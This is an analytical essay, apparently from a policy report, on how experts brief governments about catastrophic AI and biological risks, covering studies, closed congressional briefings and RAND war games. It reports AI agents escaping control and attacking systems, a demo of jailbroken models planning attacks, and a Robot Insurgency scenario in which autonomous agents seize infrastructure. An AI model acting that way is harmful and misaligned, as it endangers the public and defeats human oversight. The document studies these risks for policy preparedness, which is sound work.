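JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) concluded that the breakthroughs needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had broadly not happened. The group saw a revolution in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, but expected it to affect AGI only modestly. JASON reported that most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed", and advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest. The group also found that methods for verifying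 AI systems were immature.

Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* was more reassuring than JASON had been. JASON had reported what most computer scientists thought of the threat, but also admitted that nobody could properly check how AI systems would behave.

Five months after the study, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Deep learning then became the route to general-purpose AI, which JASON had not expected. By December 2025 Congress was ordering the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. JASON's finding about verification has held up much better, as has its observation that leading research would increasingly need organisations with huge datasets and many chips. The study was a reasonable description of 2016 but a poor guide to the following decade, partly because nobody had asked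 which developments should change the advice or set a date to revisit it.

### Studies of catastrophic risk

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, sponsored by Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, as part of the annual defence act. The act required the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to report within a year on threats that could set back or end civilisation, and to do so again every ten years. The department gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a large policy research organisation, runs for it.

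RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after Congress's deadline. It covered asteroids, very large volcanic eruptions, pandemics, severe climate change, nuclear war and AI. The researchers judged that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing, mainly because of human activity. They described AI as both a danger in itself and something that could make the other dangers worse. The Act also required FEMA to plan for survivors' basic needs and to test the plan in an exercise, but it did not require anyone to make a catastrophe less likely. The ten years it allows between assessments is a very long interval for AI.

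In late 2022 the State Department commissioned a narrower study, under a contract worth $250,000, from Gladstone AI, a small company that had been briefing officials on AI risk. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, interviewed more than 200 people in government and industry. Their *Defense in Depth* (2024) warned of urgent risks from weapons made with AI and from loss of control. It proposed a new federal agency and a law requiring government permission to train models above a set amount of computing power. It also suggested possibly making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models. The State Department attached a notice that the views were not its own. Most of the proposals were outside the department's powers, and Congress has passed no such law.

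Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in the 2019 defence act and gave it 15 members, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as chairman. Senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google also sat on it. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open its meetings to the public. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and urged far more spending on research. It wanted humans to keep control of nuclear launches, but opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Its staff drafted legislation for many of its proposals, and Congress included a good number of them in later defence acts.

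The commission's well-connected members and ready-made legislation surely helped it succeed where Gladstone, a small contractor, failed. But the commission asked Congress to spend more on something Congress already wanted, while Gladstone asked Congress to restrain a growing industry, so the comparison can't show how much the outcomes depended on who gave the advice rather than what they advised.

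### The AI Futures Steering Committee

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Congress, 2025). That December, Congress adopted the idea under a vaguer name, the AI Futures Steering Committee. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Most of the other members are the second-ranking officers of the services and senior civilians, and outside experts have no guaranteed seat.

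The law required the defence secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must draft a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, study how humans could override them, and assess what adversaries are doing. It must meet at least every three months, send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. It expires at the end of 2027.

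Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that there was no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. They point out that the law does not require the department to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that neither has happened. They worry more that the committee has no staff or budget of its own, might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and consists of very busy people who may send subordinates. The report, due in January, will be the first good evidence of whether the committee has done anything.

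The Pentagon's record with a similar body, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI, is discouraging. In October 2026 GAO reported that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). UA.News' *GAO: Pentagon filled 3 of 10 AI oversight positions* adds that the office's working council held no meetings from the end of 2024 to August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 actions in the department's plan were incomplete in April. Officials agreed that the office needed more staff but did not expect to hire any during a reorganisation.

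Some legislators are trying to preserve the new committee. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, included in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks asks for a briefing within 60 days. He suggests six subjects, all about China. One is whether AI could soon speed up its own development. The signers of the July letter feared this, but Banks asks whether it would give one country a lasting lead. Hegseth had already stated his own priorities in a January memorandum, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

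Representative Valerie Foushee proposed in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that the Pentagon review catastrophic risks from its own use of advanced AI. The Pentagon has also merged its two main boards of outside advisers, the 70-year-old Defense Science Board and the newer Defense Innovation Board. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) reports that officials want to streamline advice. The merger also leaves outside scientists with one board to approach instead of two.

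### Whom the Cold War advisers served

Historians disagree about what scientific advisers achieved in the Cold War. Adler argues that leaders relied on abstract models because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war they could learn from, and that the experts who supplied the models shaped what leaders expected. In Adler's account, the American government chose some of these ideas as its basis for negotiation, and they spread to the Soviet Union, partly through contacts between scientists. Adler draws on advisers' memoirs, congressional testimony, Soviet publications and interviews. These are good evidence of what the experts believed but weaker evidence of how much they mattered, because advisers tend to remember the times when their advice was heard.

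Benjamin Wilson, a Harvard historian, disputes this account in *Strange Stability* (2025). He challenges the theory of strategic stability, which holds that neither side will strike first if both can hit back afterwards. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson argues that American strategists wanted protected missiles before they had the theory, and later used it flexibly to defend policies they preferred for other reasons. His evidence is this order of events and the advisers' ties to weapons contractors and other military institutions, many of them hidden from the public. He says the advisers always argued for more weapons research and dismissed disarmament as utopian, positions that suited the institutions they represented. He suspects that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential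 advisers of this kind. At least one member of the National Security Commission on AI fits that description.

Missile defence is a difficult case for Wilson. Contractors stood to earn a great deal from it, yet the strategist Herman Kahn, quoted by Adler, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke in public or advised on defence opposed the system. Most senior officers also found the new theories odd, because these seemed to imply that the United States should leave Soviet missiles alone and its own cities undefended. Wilson could reply that the laboratories lost little, since the 1972 treaty still allowed research on missile defences. JASON's 1995 study also fits both accounts, since it contradicted the Pentagon's position on testing and called for steady funding for the laboratories.

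The dissertation *Containing science* gives a third account, in which scientists did challenge nuclear weapons and the government defeated them. Officials questioned the loyalty of some scientists, promoted experts who favoured the weapons, and borrowed the critics' arguments when useful. The dissertation's conclusion that the scientists consistently lost is hard to reconcile with the treaties of 1963 and 1972, unless only disarmament counts as success.

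Part of the dispute is about what counts as success, and no document will settle that. The rest could be tested on cases where the theory of stability supported one decision about a weapon and an adviser's employer stood to gain from the opposite decision. Comparing dated drafts of the advice with consulting contracts would show whether the adviser followed the theory or the employer's interest. For the 1972 treaty, Soviet records would be more useful. Adler himself lists other reasons why Moscow signed, including the American lead in technology and the hope of saving money. If Soviet leaders mostly discussed those, the experts' ideas mattered less than he believes. The missile defence fight suggests that advisers could oppose a weapon their sponsors wanted, but there is much less evidence that they were willing to oppose the research behind it.

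## Closed briefings for officials and legislators

In a briefing, an expert explains a subject to officials, legislators or their staff and then answers questions. It takes about an hour, while a commissioned study can take a year or more. Almost anyone with something to show can ask to give a briefing, and for most outsiders it is the easiest way to reach the national security community. But officials attend many briefings and probably act on few of them.

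### From request to follow-up

Either side can propose a briefing. A committee chairman may invite a company whose product is in the news, or an advocate may e-mail the staff member who handles technology for a legislator. Sometimes a law requires an agency to give one.

The host decides whether to admit one office, a committee or a whole chamber, but cannot make legislators attend. When Anthropic demonstrated its hacking model Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee on 13 May 2026, the committee's senior Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee missed it, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. One of them, Delia Ramirez, was going to get a summary from staff. Legislators often learn what happened at a briefing this way, in a staff member's words.

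Some presenters bring slides, and others bring a live demonstration or an object to pass around. Experienced ones finish with a request, which lobbyists call "the ask". They might ask the legislator to sponsor a bill, sign a letter or put a question to a witness.

Congressional staff prepare most of what a legislator does. After a useful briefing, a staff member can write a memo, draft hearing questions, add a paragraph to a bill or ask GAO for a study. In the executive branch, the usual product is an options paper for one of the committees under the National Security Council. Staff can also send the experts a draft to comment on. Semafor reported that in September 2026 AI companies and advocacy groups were giving staff comments on an unpublished bipartisan Senate bill about catastrophic AI risks. A chance to correct a bill's wording is probably worth more than an hour with the senator, and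 a good briefing is one way to become someone staff consult.

### Classified, private and public sessions

In a classified session, everyone except the legislators needs a clearance, phones stay outside, and nobody may repeat the secret parts. The presenter can describe intelligence that no outside expert has seen, but staff cannot quote it in a public document, and outsiders cannot easily judge how the session went. In September 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a legally required classified briefing on defence strategy. *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, reports that Colby arrived without the expected update. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called the session "just sort of dodge and punt". Another Republican, Jim Banks, said it had answered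 all his questions, and the chairman declined to discuss it.

A private session involves no classified material, but the host keeps the press and public out. Legislators can ask basic questions without cameras and are free to discuss the session later. People often confuse private sessions with classified ones. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed forums on AI with company executives and critics. Fortune (2023) described the forums as classified, though they were only private, and reported that researchers, journalists and advocates wanted more openness. Senators had received a separate classified briefing on AI, which NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI* covered. The complaint about openness still stands, because when a company speaks in private, competitors and independent scientists can't hear its claims and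 correct them.

Public hearings leave a record that anyone can check, which private sessions rarely do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once forecast AI progress for OpenAI, had five minutes to speak before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and published his statement as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He put the chance that AI companies automate their own research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent, a forecast readers will be able to hold him to. He asked for much more openness about incidents in which AI agents had escaped control, and he wanted the companies to use perhaps 10 per cent of their computing power for AI research instead of about half.

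### The Cobra Event and the money for biodefence

In early 1998 President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller by the journalist Richard Preston in which a lone scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus. Preston had talked to weapons scientists while writing it. In a January 1999 interview, published in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999), Clinton said that novelists with imagination are sometimes right and that Preston's sources had seemed credible to him. Clinton asked his officials whether such an attack was possible, and the White House arranged for scientists to brief him.

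According to the White House's *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998), the meeting on 10 April 1998 was held to discuss what advances in technology meant for controlling and responding to the threat from biological weapons. A photograph in the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) identifies most of the people at the table. The outsiders included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics who had warned about germ weapons since the 1960s; Craig Venter, who ran a leading institute for reading genomes; Lucy Shapiro, a Stanford biologist; Barbara Rosenberg, an arms control expert; Thomas Monath of the vaccine company OraVax; and Jerome Hauer, who managed emergencies for New York City. The officials included the health secretary, the national security adviser, the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman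 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The defence secretary and the attorney general attended part of the meeting.

Clinton's spokesman said afterwards that they had reviewed the threat from foreign states and domestic attackers, and the procedures for responding (The White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry*, 1998). Much of the discussion concerned classified assessments, according to an official summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (1998). The scientists therefore learned part of what the government knew, and they spoke in front of both the President and the officials who would have to fund any new programme.

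In May the scientists followed up with written recommendations to Clinton, including a stockpile of vaccines and drugs that they estimated would cost about $420 million. On 22 May he announced that the country would build one, and in June he asked Congress for an extra $294 million for defences against biological and chemical attack. Congress gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention $51 million to start the stockpile. The following January, in *Remarks by the President on Keeping America Secure for the 21st Century* (1999), Clinton thanked Lederberg and proposed spending nearly $1.4 billion on protection against chemical and biological terrorism, more than double the level two years earlier. Lederberg also spoke at the event (White House record of Sandy Berger's remarks, 1999). The stockpile's first emergency delivery went to New York on 11 September 2001.

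Few briefings can be traced so clearly from a meeting to a budget, but many other events were pushing the government in the same direction. A paper from the Hoover Institution (1998) describes two from 1995: the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed twelve people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and a man with white supremacist ties bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail order. The police arrested him again in Nevada in 1998, on a suspicion that turned out to be false. Iraq admitted in 1995 to making biological weapons, and by then a veteran of the old American germ weapons programme was telling a seminar that the only questions were when and where terrorists would strike. In 1996 Congress passed a law to train cities for such attacks. A defector from the Soviet programme went public in February 1998, and a government exercise with an invented virus went badly that March.

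Spending would therefore probably have increased somewhat even without the novel or the meeting. Clinton's personal interest probably made the increase come sooner and directed more of it to medicine. It is unclear whether the money was well spent. GAO complained in 1999 that agencies were buying defences without a sound assessment of which attacks were likely. One of the scientists, Monath, also had a commercial interest, as his employer made vaccines and won a large government contract for smallpox vaccine in 2000. His advice may have been good, but someone working for a vaccine maker was likely to recommend vaccines.

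### Casagrande's test tubes

Twenty-five years later, in 2023, Rocco Casagrande used an object to make much the same argument about AI to White House officials. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, had tested Anthropic's chatbot for dangerous biological knowledge. He brought a black box slightly larger than a Rubik's Cube to the briefing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if correctly assembled, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

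The policy closest to Casagrande's demonstration is part of the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It led to a rule requiring scientists with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Two days later, Vice President Harris warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons", according to Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. Casagrande deserves some of the credit, since the order dealt with the purchase that his box illustrated. But the government had published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and Dario Amodei gave senators a similar warning about AI and biology in July 2023.

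The box was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because it showed that a trained biochemist could obtain the ingredients, whereas officials were worried about what an untrained person could do with them. In January 2024 RAND published a trial in which teams planning a biological attack did no measurably better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. Models have become far more capable since, so that result is little guide to the danger now, but it suggests that in 2023 the props implied more danger than the evidence supported.

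President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. About 30 people had worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term, according to a Washington Post story relayed by The Jerusalem Post. The new administration cut the team, and at times nobody in the White House worked only on the subject. By August 2026 officials were trying to rebuild biological defences because of new fears about AI. A former White House expert quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) doubted that they still had the means to make lasting policy. The 2023 measures depended much more on a president's signature and staff than did the 1998 stockpile, which outlived Clinton's presidency because Congress had paid for it and an agency ran it.

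### What practitioners advise, and what ControlAI counts

Most advice on giving briefings comes from the people who give them. One advocate, who held more than 50 meetings with congressional staff in mid-2023, found that short, unsolicited e-mails were often enough to get an appointment. The advocate later revised some of the lessons. Arguing that AI matters for national security was useful in 2023, but officials now mostly accept this. They need to hear exactly how things could go wrong, especially if AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them, and they need something they can use, such as draft legislation or a memo asking a named agency to take a specific action.

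The advocate also warned that Washington's standard response to a dangerous technology is to make sure the United States develops it first. That makes sense when the danger comes from a rival, but much less when it comes from the technology itself, so a presenter has to explain the difference. The advocate also recommends speaking in terms of American interests, since officials judge proposals that way. The two pieces of advice are hard to follow together, because a presenter who talks about American advantage to win a hearing may leave the audience more eager to speed up development.

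Another suggestion was to prepare for a sensible newcomer rather than for an opponent who already knows the arguments. A House roundtable on 16 April 2026 suggests what newcomers worry about. According to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and another about fake pornography. A third feared that an AI system might stop American forces from killing an enemy because it judged the act immoral. Anyone who had come to discuss loss of control would have had to explain the basics first.

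ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), has published the largest counts of such meetings. Andrea (2026) writes in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. More than 110 British lawmakers had joined its coalition, which recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. The report also credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff testified.

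The 40 per cent or so obtained by dividing 110 by 279 is not a reliable estimate of how many lawmakers come round after a briefing. The 279 are spread over several countries, the 110 are all British, and some may have joined without a briefing. "Lawmaker" is also a broad term. The staff member who gave the first 70 or so British briefings wrote in 2025 that just under a third were for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have no power over defence. People who accepted an invitation to hear about the dangers of AI were probably more open to the message than those who ignored it, and signing a statement is easy for a politician.

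The briefings came alongside a public campaign. ControlAI says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials, and such messages can have a large effect even without briefings. In a 2008 field experiment in New Mexico, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen state legislators a poll of their own constituents on a spending plan. Those legislators then voted more in line with local opinion than their colleagues did. ControlAI could run a similar experiment by offering briefings to a random half of the legislators on its list and comparing what both halves later sign, ask and vote for. For now, the counts are good evidence of attention, and the signatures are weak evidence of changed belief. The debates and hearings are further evidence of attention, and they require more of legislators than a signature does.

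### Congress in 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee held three closed sessions on AI within two days in April 2026. At the first, on 22 April, researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security let House members type questions into models with their safeguards removed. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), Politico's account reprinted on the committee's page, reports that the researchers had asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, but the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

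Members left the briefing alarmed, and some called for guardrails. They had learned that altered models will answer such questions and are easy to obtain. That does not show whether the answers were any good, or better than a search engine's, and a legislator is not well placed to judge this during a briefing.

The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on models with advanced hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), they discussed the danger to critical infrastructure, such as water and power, and the White House's accusation that China was copying American models. OpenAI had also briefed several other committees and the White House that week. Both companies spent record amounts for them on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*,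 with Anthropic spending $1.6 million.

At the live demonstration of Mythos on 13 May, members watched the model find software flaws. Anthropic had come to warn about a dangerous product, but a committee aide told reporters that the demonstration had reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies. There is a case for this, since defenders need to find the flaws before attackers do. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) adds that members asked about safeguards and about keeping advanced chips from China. Neither outlet's account mentions loss of control. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee heard about Mythos separately, from the general who runs the National Security Agency.

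The committee followed up in June with a public hearing, where witnesses called for secure development and American leadership (House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership*, 2026). In April, its chairman had opened a joint investigation into the risks of Chinese AI models. The briefings drew attention and may have strengthened the case for giving agencies access to Mythos.

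Senator Bernie Sanders invited a different set of speakers to brief his colleagues. On 29 April he had hosted a livestreamed discussion of extinction risk with two researchers based in North America and two in China, where he complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). In September he wrote to his fellow senators offering a private one-hour discussion on 16 September, open to both parties (Curi, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, 2026). The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents that summer. Nobody from the big AI companies was due to speak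 (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026).

Hinton told members of Congress that there might be only a year left to put safeguards in place before people lost control of AI entirely, according to an NBC report cited in Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. Sanders said he sensed growing urgency among his colleagues. Because private briefings have no public attendance list, outsiders cannot tell how many senators attended or whether any had been sceptical beforehand.

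A week later, on 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence (PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders had already announced the ban on 3 September (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), so the briefing did not prompt the bill. It also did little to cause the alarm in Congress, which Solender (2026) had described in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* five days before the briefing. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said the weekend before that companies should police safety themselves and that hurried regulation would lose the race to China (KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026).

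Tegmark was more hopeful, saying after the session that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He had also spoken at one of Schumer's forums in 2023, when he said Congress was moving too slowly (Washington Examiner, *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*). Three years later he was still explaining the danger to senators, but now he had a real incident to point to and a colleague who had investigated it.

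### The Politburo's study sessions

Since 2002 China's Politburo, the group of about two dozen senior officials at the top of the Communist Party, has met several times a year for a briefing called a "collective study" session. The leadership chooses the topic, and party offices review the lecture beforehand. One or two experts, usually from a state university or institute, give the lecture and offer policy suggestions. The members discuss it, and then the General Secretary speaks. State media name the lecturer and report the General Secretary's speech but do not publish the lecture.

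The Politburo studied AI in October 2018 and again on 25 April 2025, when Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xi Jinping told the members that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

A lecturer there has the attention of all the top decision-makers, which neither Sanders nor ControlAI could arrange in Washington. But independent campaigners cannot ask to speak, and an expert whose views seriously displeased the party would be unlikely to be invited. It is also hard to credit a lecture with changing policy. China's national emergency plan had included AI safety since February 2025, two months before Zheng spoke. The session probably did more to inform officials across the country of what the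 leadership had already decided than to change the views of those attending.

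## Tabletop exercises, war games and fictional scenarios

Participants in a tabletop exercise take official roles in an invented crisis and have to decide what the government should do next, whereas people at a briefing only have to listen. In a war game, two or more opposing teams make moves and umpires work out the results. Both formats suit dangers that no government has dealt with, such as AI systems running out of control on a national scale, because there are no records to study and no veterans to ask.

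### The Day After method

Researchers at RAND developed the Day After method in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. In the classic version, players first face a crisis set a few years ahead and have a limited time to agree on advice for the President. Then the organisers move the story forward to when the crisis is much worse, perhaps because somebody has used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they bring the players back to the present and ask what the government should do now to prevent the crisis or make it less severe. In 1995 RAND used the same method to study attacks on computer networks.

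RAND now uses a shorter version to study AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effects of AGI are so uncertain that Washington will probably make most of its policy in response to particular crises, so the exercises are meant to find out beforehand what officials would need in one. Starting with a crisis is debatable, because a session that opens with a disaster leads players to think about coping with it. Only some of the AGI sessions have included the old third step, in which players consider prevention.

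### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency is the exercise that comes closest to the fears of AI safety campaigners. It lasts two hours, needs no preparation and takes ten to sixteen players, who act as the principals of the National Security Council. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players should represent their departments' interests but don't have to imitate the actual officeholders.

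In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs them and takes questions, and the players discuss what to recommend to the President.

Players argued mostly about who was responsible. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should then move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before it spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and co-operate closely with it at the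 same time, so if it misjudged who was responsible, it might start a confrontation with a country whose help it needed. Players also found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and better protecting military communications.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown. In all four runs of the exercise, players now said that international co-operation, including with China, was vital. They also wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Since the agents did not communicate, some players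 asked for an analysis of their motives. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet links that any response would depend on. In two runs, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

Above all, players wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly and trace its owner. This might mean a partnership with the AI companies, where most of the experts work. Players also wanted to be able to shut down vehicles, robots and infrastructure selectively, which they doubted the government could do now. They asked for a response plan written in advance, a private line to Beijing for this kind of emergency, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. In every run, at least some players also wanted to develop AI for cyberdefence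 faster.

RAND ran the four sessions over about two months, starting in spring 2025. The attendance figures add up to 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the level of principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and similar organisations, and in the third session nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. The results therefore only partly reflect what officials think.

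### The wider series and the European exercises

Robot Insurgency is one of nine scenarios in a RAND project whose goal is "not prediction but preparedness", according to Girven, who works on it. He counted 52 runs across the nine scenarios by October 2025. The runs took up more than 1,400 player hours, or about 700 seats at two hours each.

Another scenario, Two Moonshots, focuses more on rivalry. Players hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company claims to have reached it already and wants government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which shares its title with RAND's other reports on the series, describes six runs. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing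 to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

In a third scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to design. It causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, a much larger sample than for Robot Insurgency. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about how much AI had changed the biological threat, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

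RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran a similar game in three sessions with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had fifteen to twenty officials, who played cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published in July, reports the results. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had paid for the model and praised it in public, so acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

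In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anybody could download. The government had been able to pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this no longer solved the problem. The officials spent a long time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and afterwards wanted agreed thresholds for declaring one. They also wanted their own experts to assess models, because during the crisis they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

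The American and European groups both asked for independent technical knowledge. This is one of the more useful results of the series because the crises and the governments were so different. The format may partly explain it, though, since organisers withhold information to make these exercises difficult, and players naturally ask for more.

### What an exercise can measure

An exercise gives fairly good evidence about which questions experienced people raise under pressure, what they disagree about and which powers they wrongly assume they have. It gives no evidence about how likely the crisis is. It is also a poor guide to what a real cabinet would do, because the players don't answer to voters or allies and the exercise lasts only two hours.

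It is harder to say whether playing changes anybody's mind. Smith and colleagues rely on notes of the discussions, from which RAND analysts later picked out the main issues. Readers can't tell from such notes what a player learned and what the player already believed. The results of Two Moonshots suggest that earlier beliefs matter a great deal, since players' advice followed their view of which danger was worse. To measure any change, the organisers could ask players the same questions before the exercise, just after it and six months later, and compare their answers with those of people still waiting to play.

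Researchers have run more rigorous games. Between 2018 and 2020 the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues had 580 people play the same crisis between two nuclear-armed states. They varied which teams had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command network and which had to worry about a weakness in their own. The scenario was otherwise the same, so they could estimate how each condition affected the teams' choices. RAND's team changed Robot Insurgency slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible for exploring a subject but makes the runs harder to compare. The team plans further runs in which players can identify the attacker quickly, which should show whether better attribution would help as much as players expect.

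### Dark Winter

The best-known exercise on a catastrophic technology risk simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It took place on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. John Hamre, who led the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had the idea. Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby, of a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, designed it with two colleagues from another institute. They wanted senior security experts to take biological weapons more seriously and to act.

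According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' own account, former senator Sam Nunn played the President and former CIA director James Woolsey played the CIA director. Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists questioned the "President" at a press conference. The organisers wanted players who knew how officials would react and whom serving officials would believe afterwards.

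In *Dark Winter*, an exercise from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, the players held three meetings of an imaginary National Security Council, covering about two weeks. At the first, they learned that there were some 50 known or suspected cases in three states and that the country had 12 million doses of vaccine. They decided to isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. By the sixth day there were 2,000 cases in 15 states. By the thirteenth there were 16,000, at least 1,000 people had died and the vaccine had run out. The epidemic was still out of control when the exercise ended. The script called for video news clips at five points, some showing dying patients. The "attorney general" and a governor quarrelled over who should command the National Guard.

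The sociologist Andrew Lakoff points out in *Unprepared* that no decision open to the players could have prevented the crisis. The designers assumed that terrorists in three shopping malls had infected 3,000 people, and that each patient would infect ten more. They took that rate from Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak, one of 34 they looked at in Europe between 1958 and 1973. Lakoff writes that they chose it because it would produce a growing crisis, not because it was the most likely rate.

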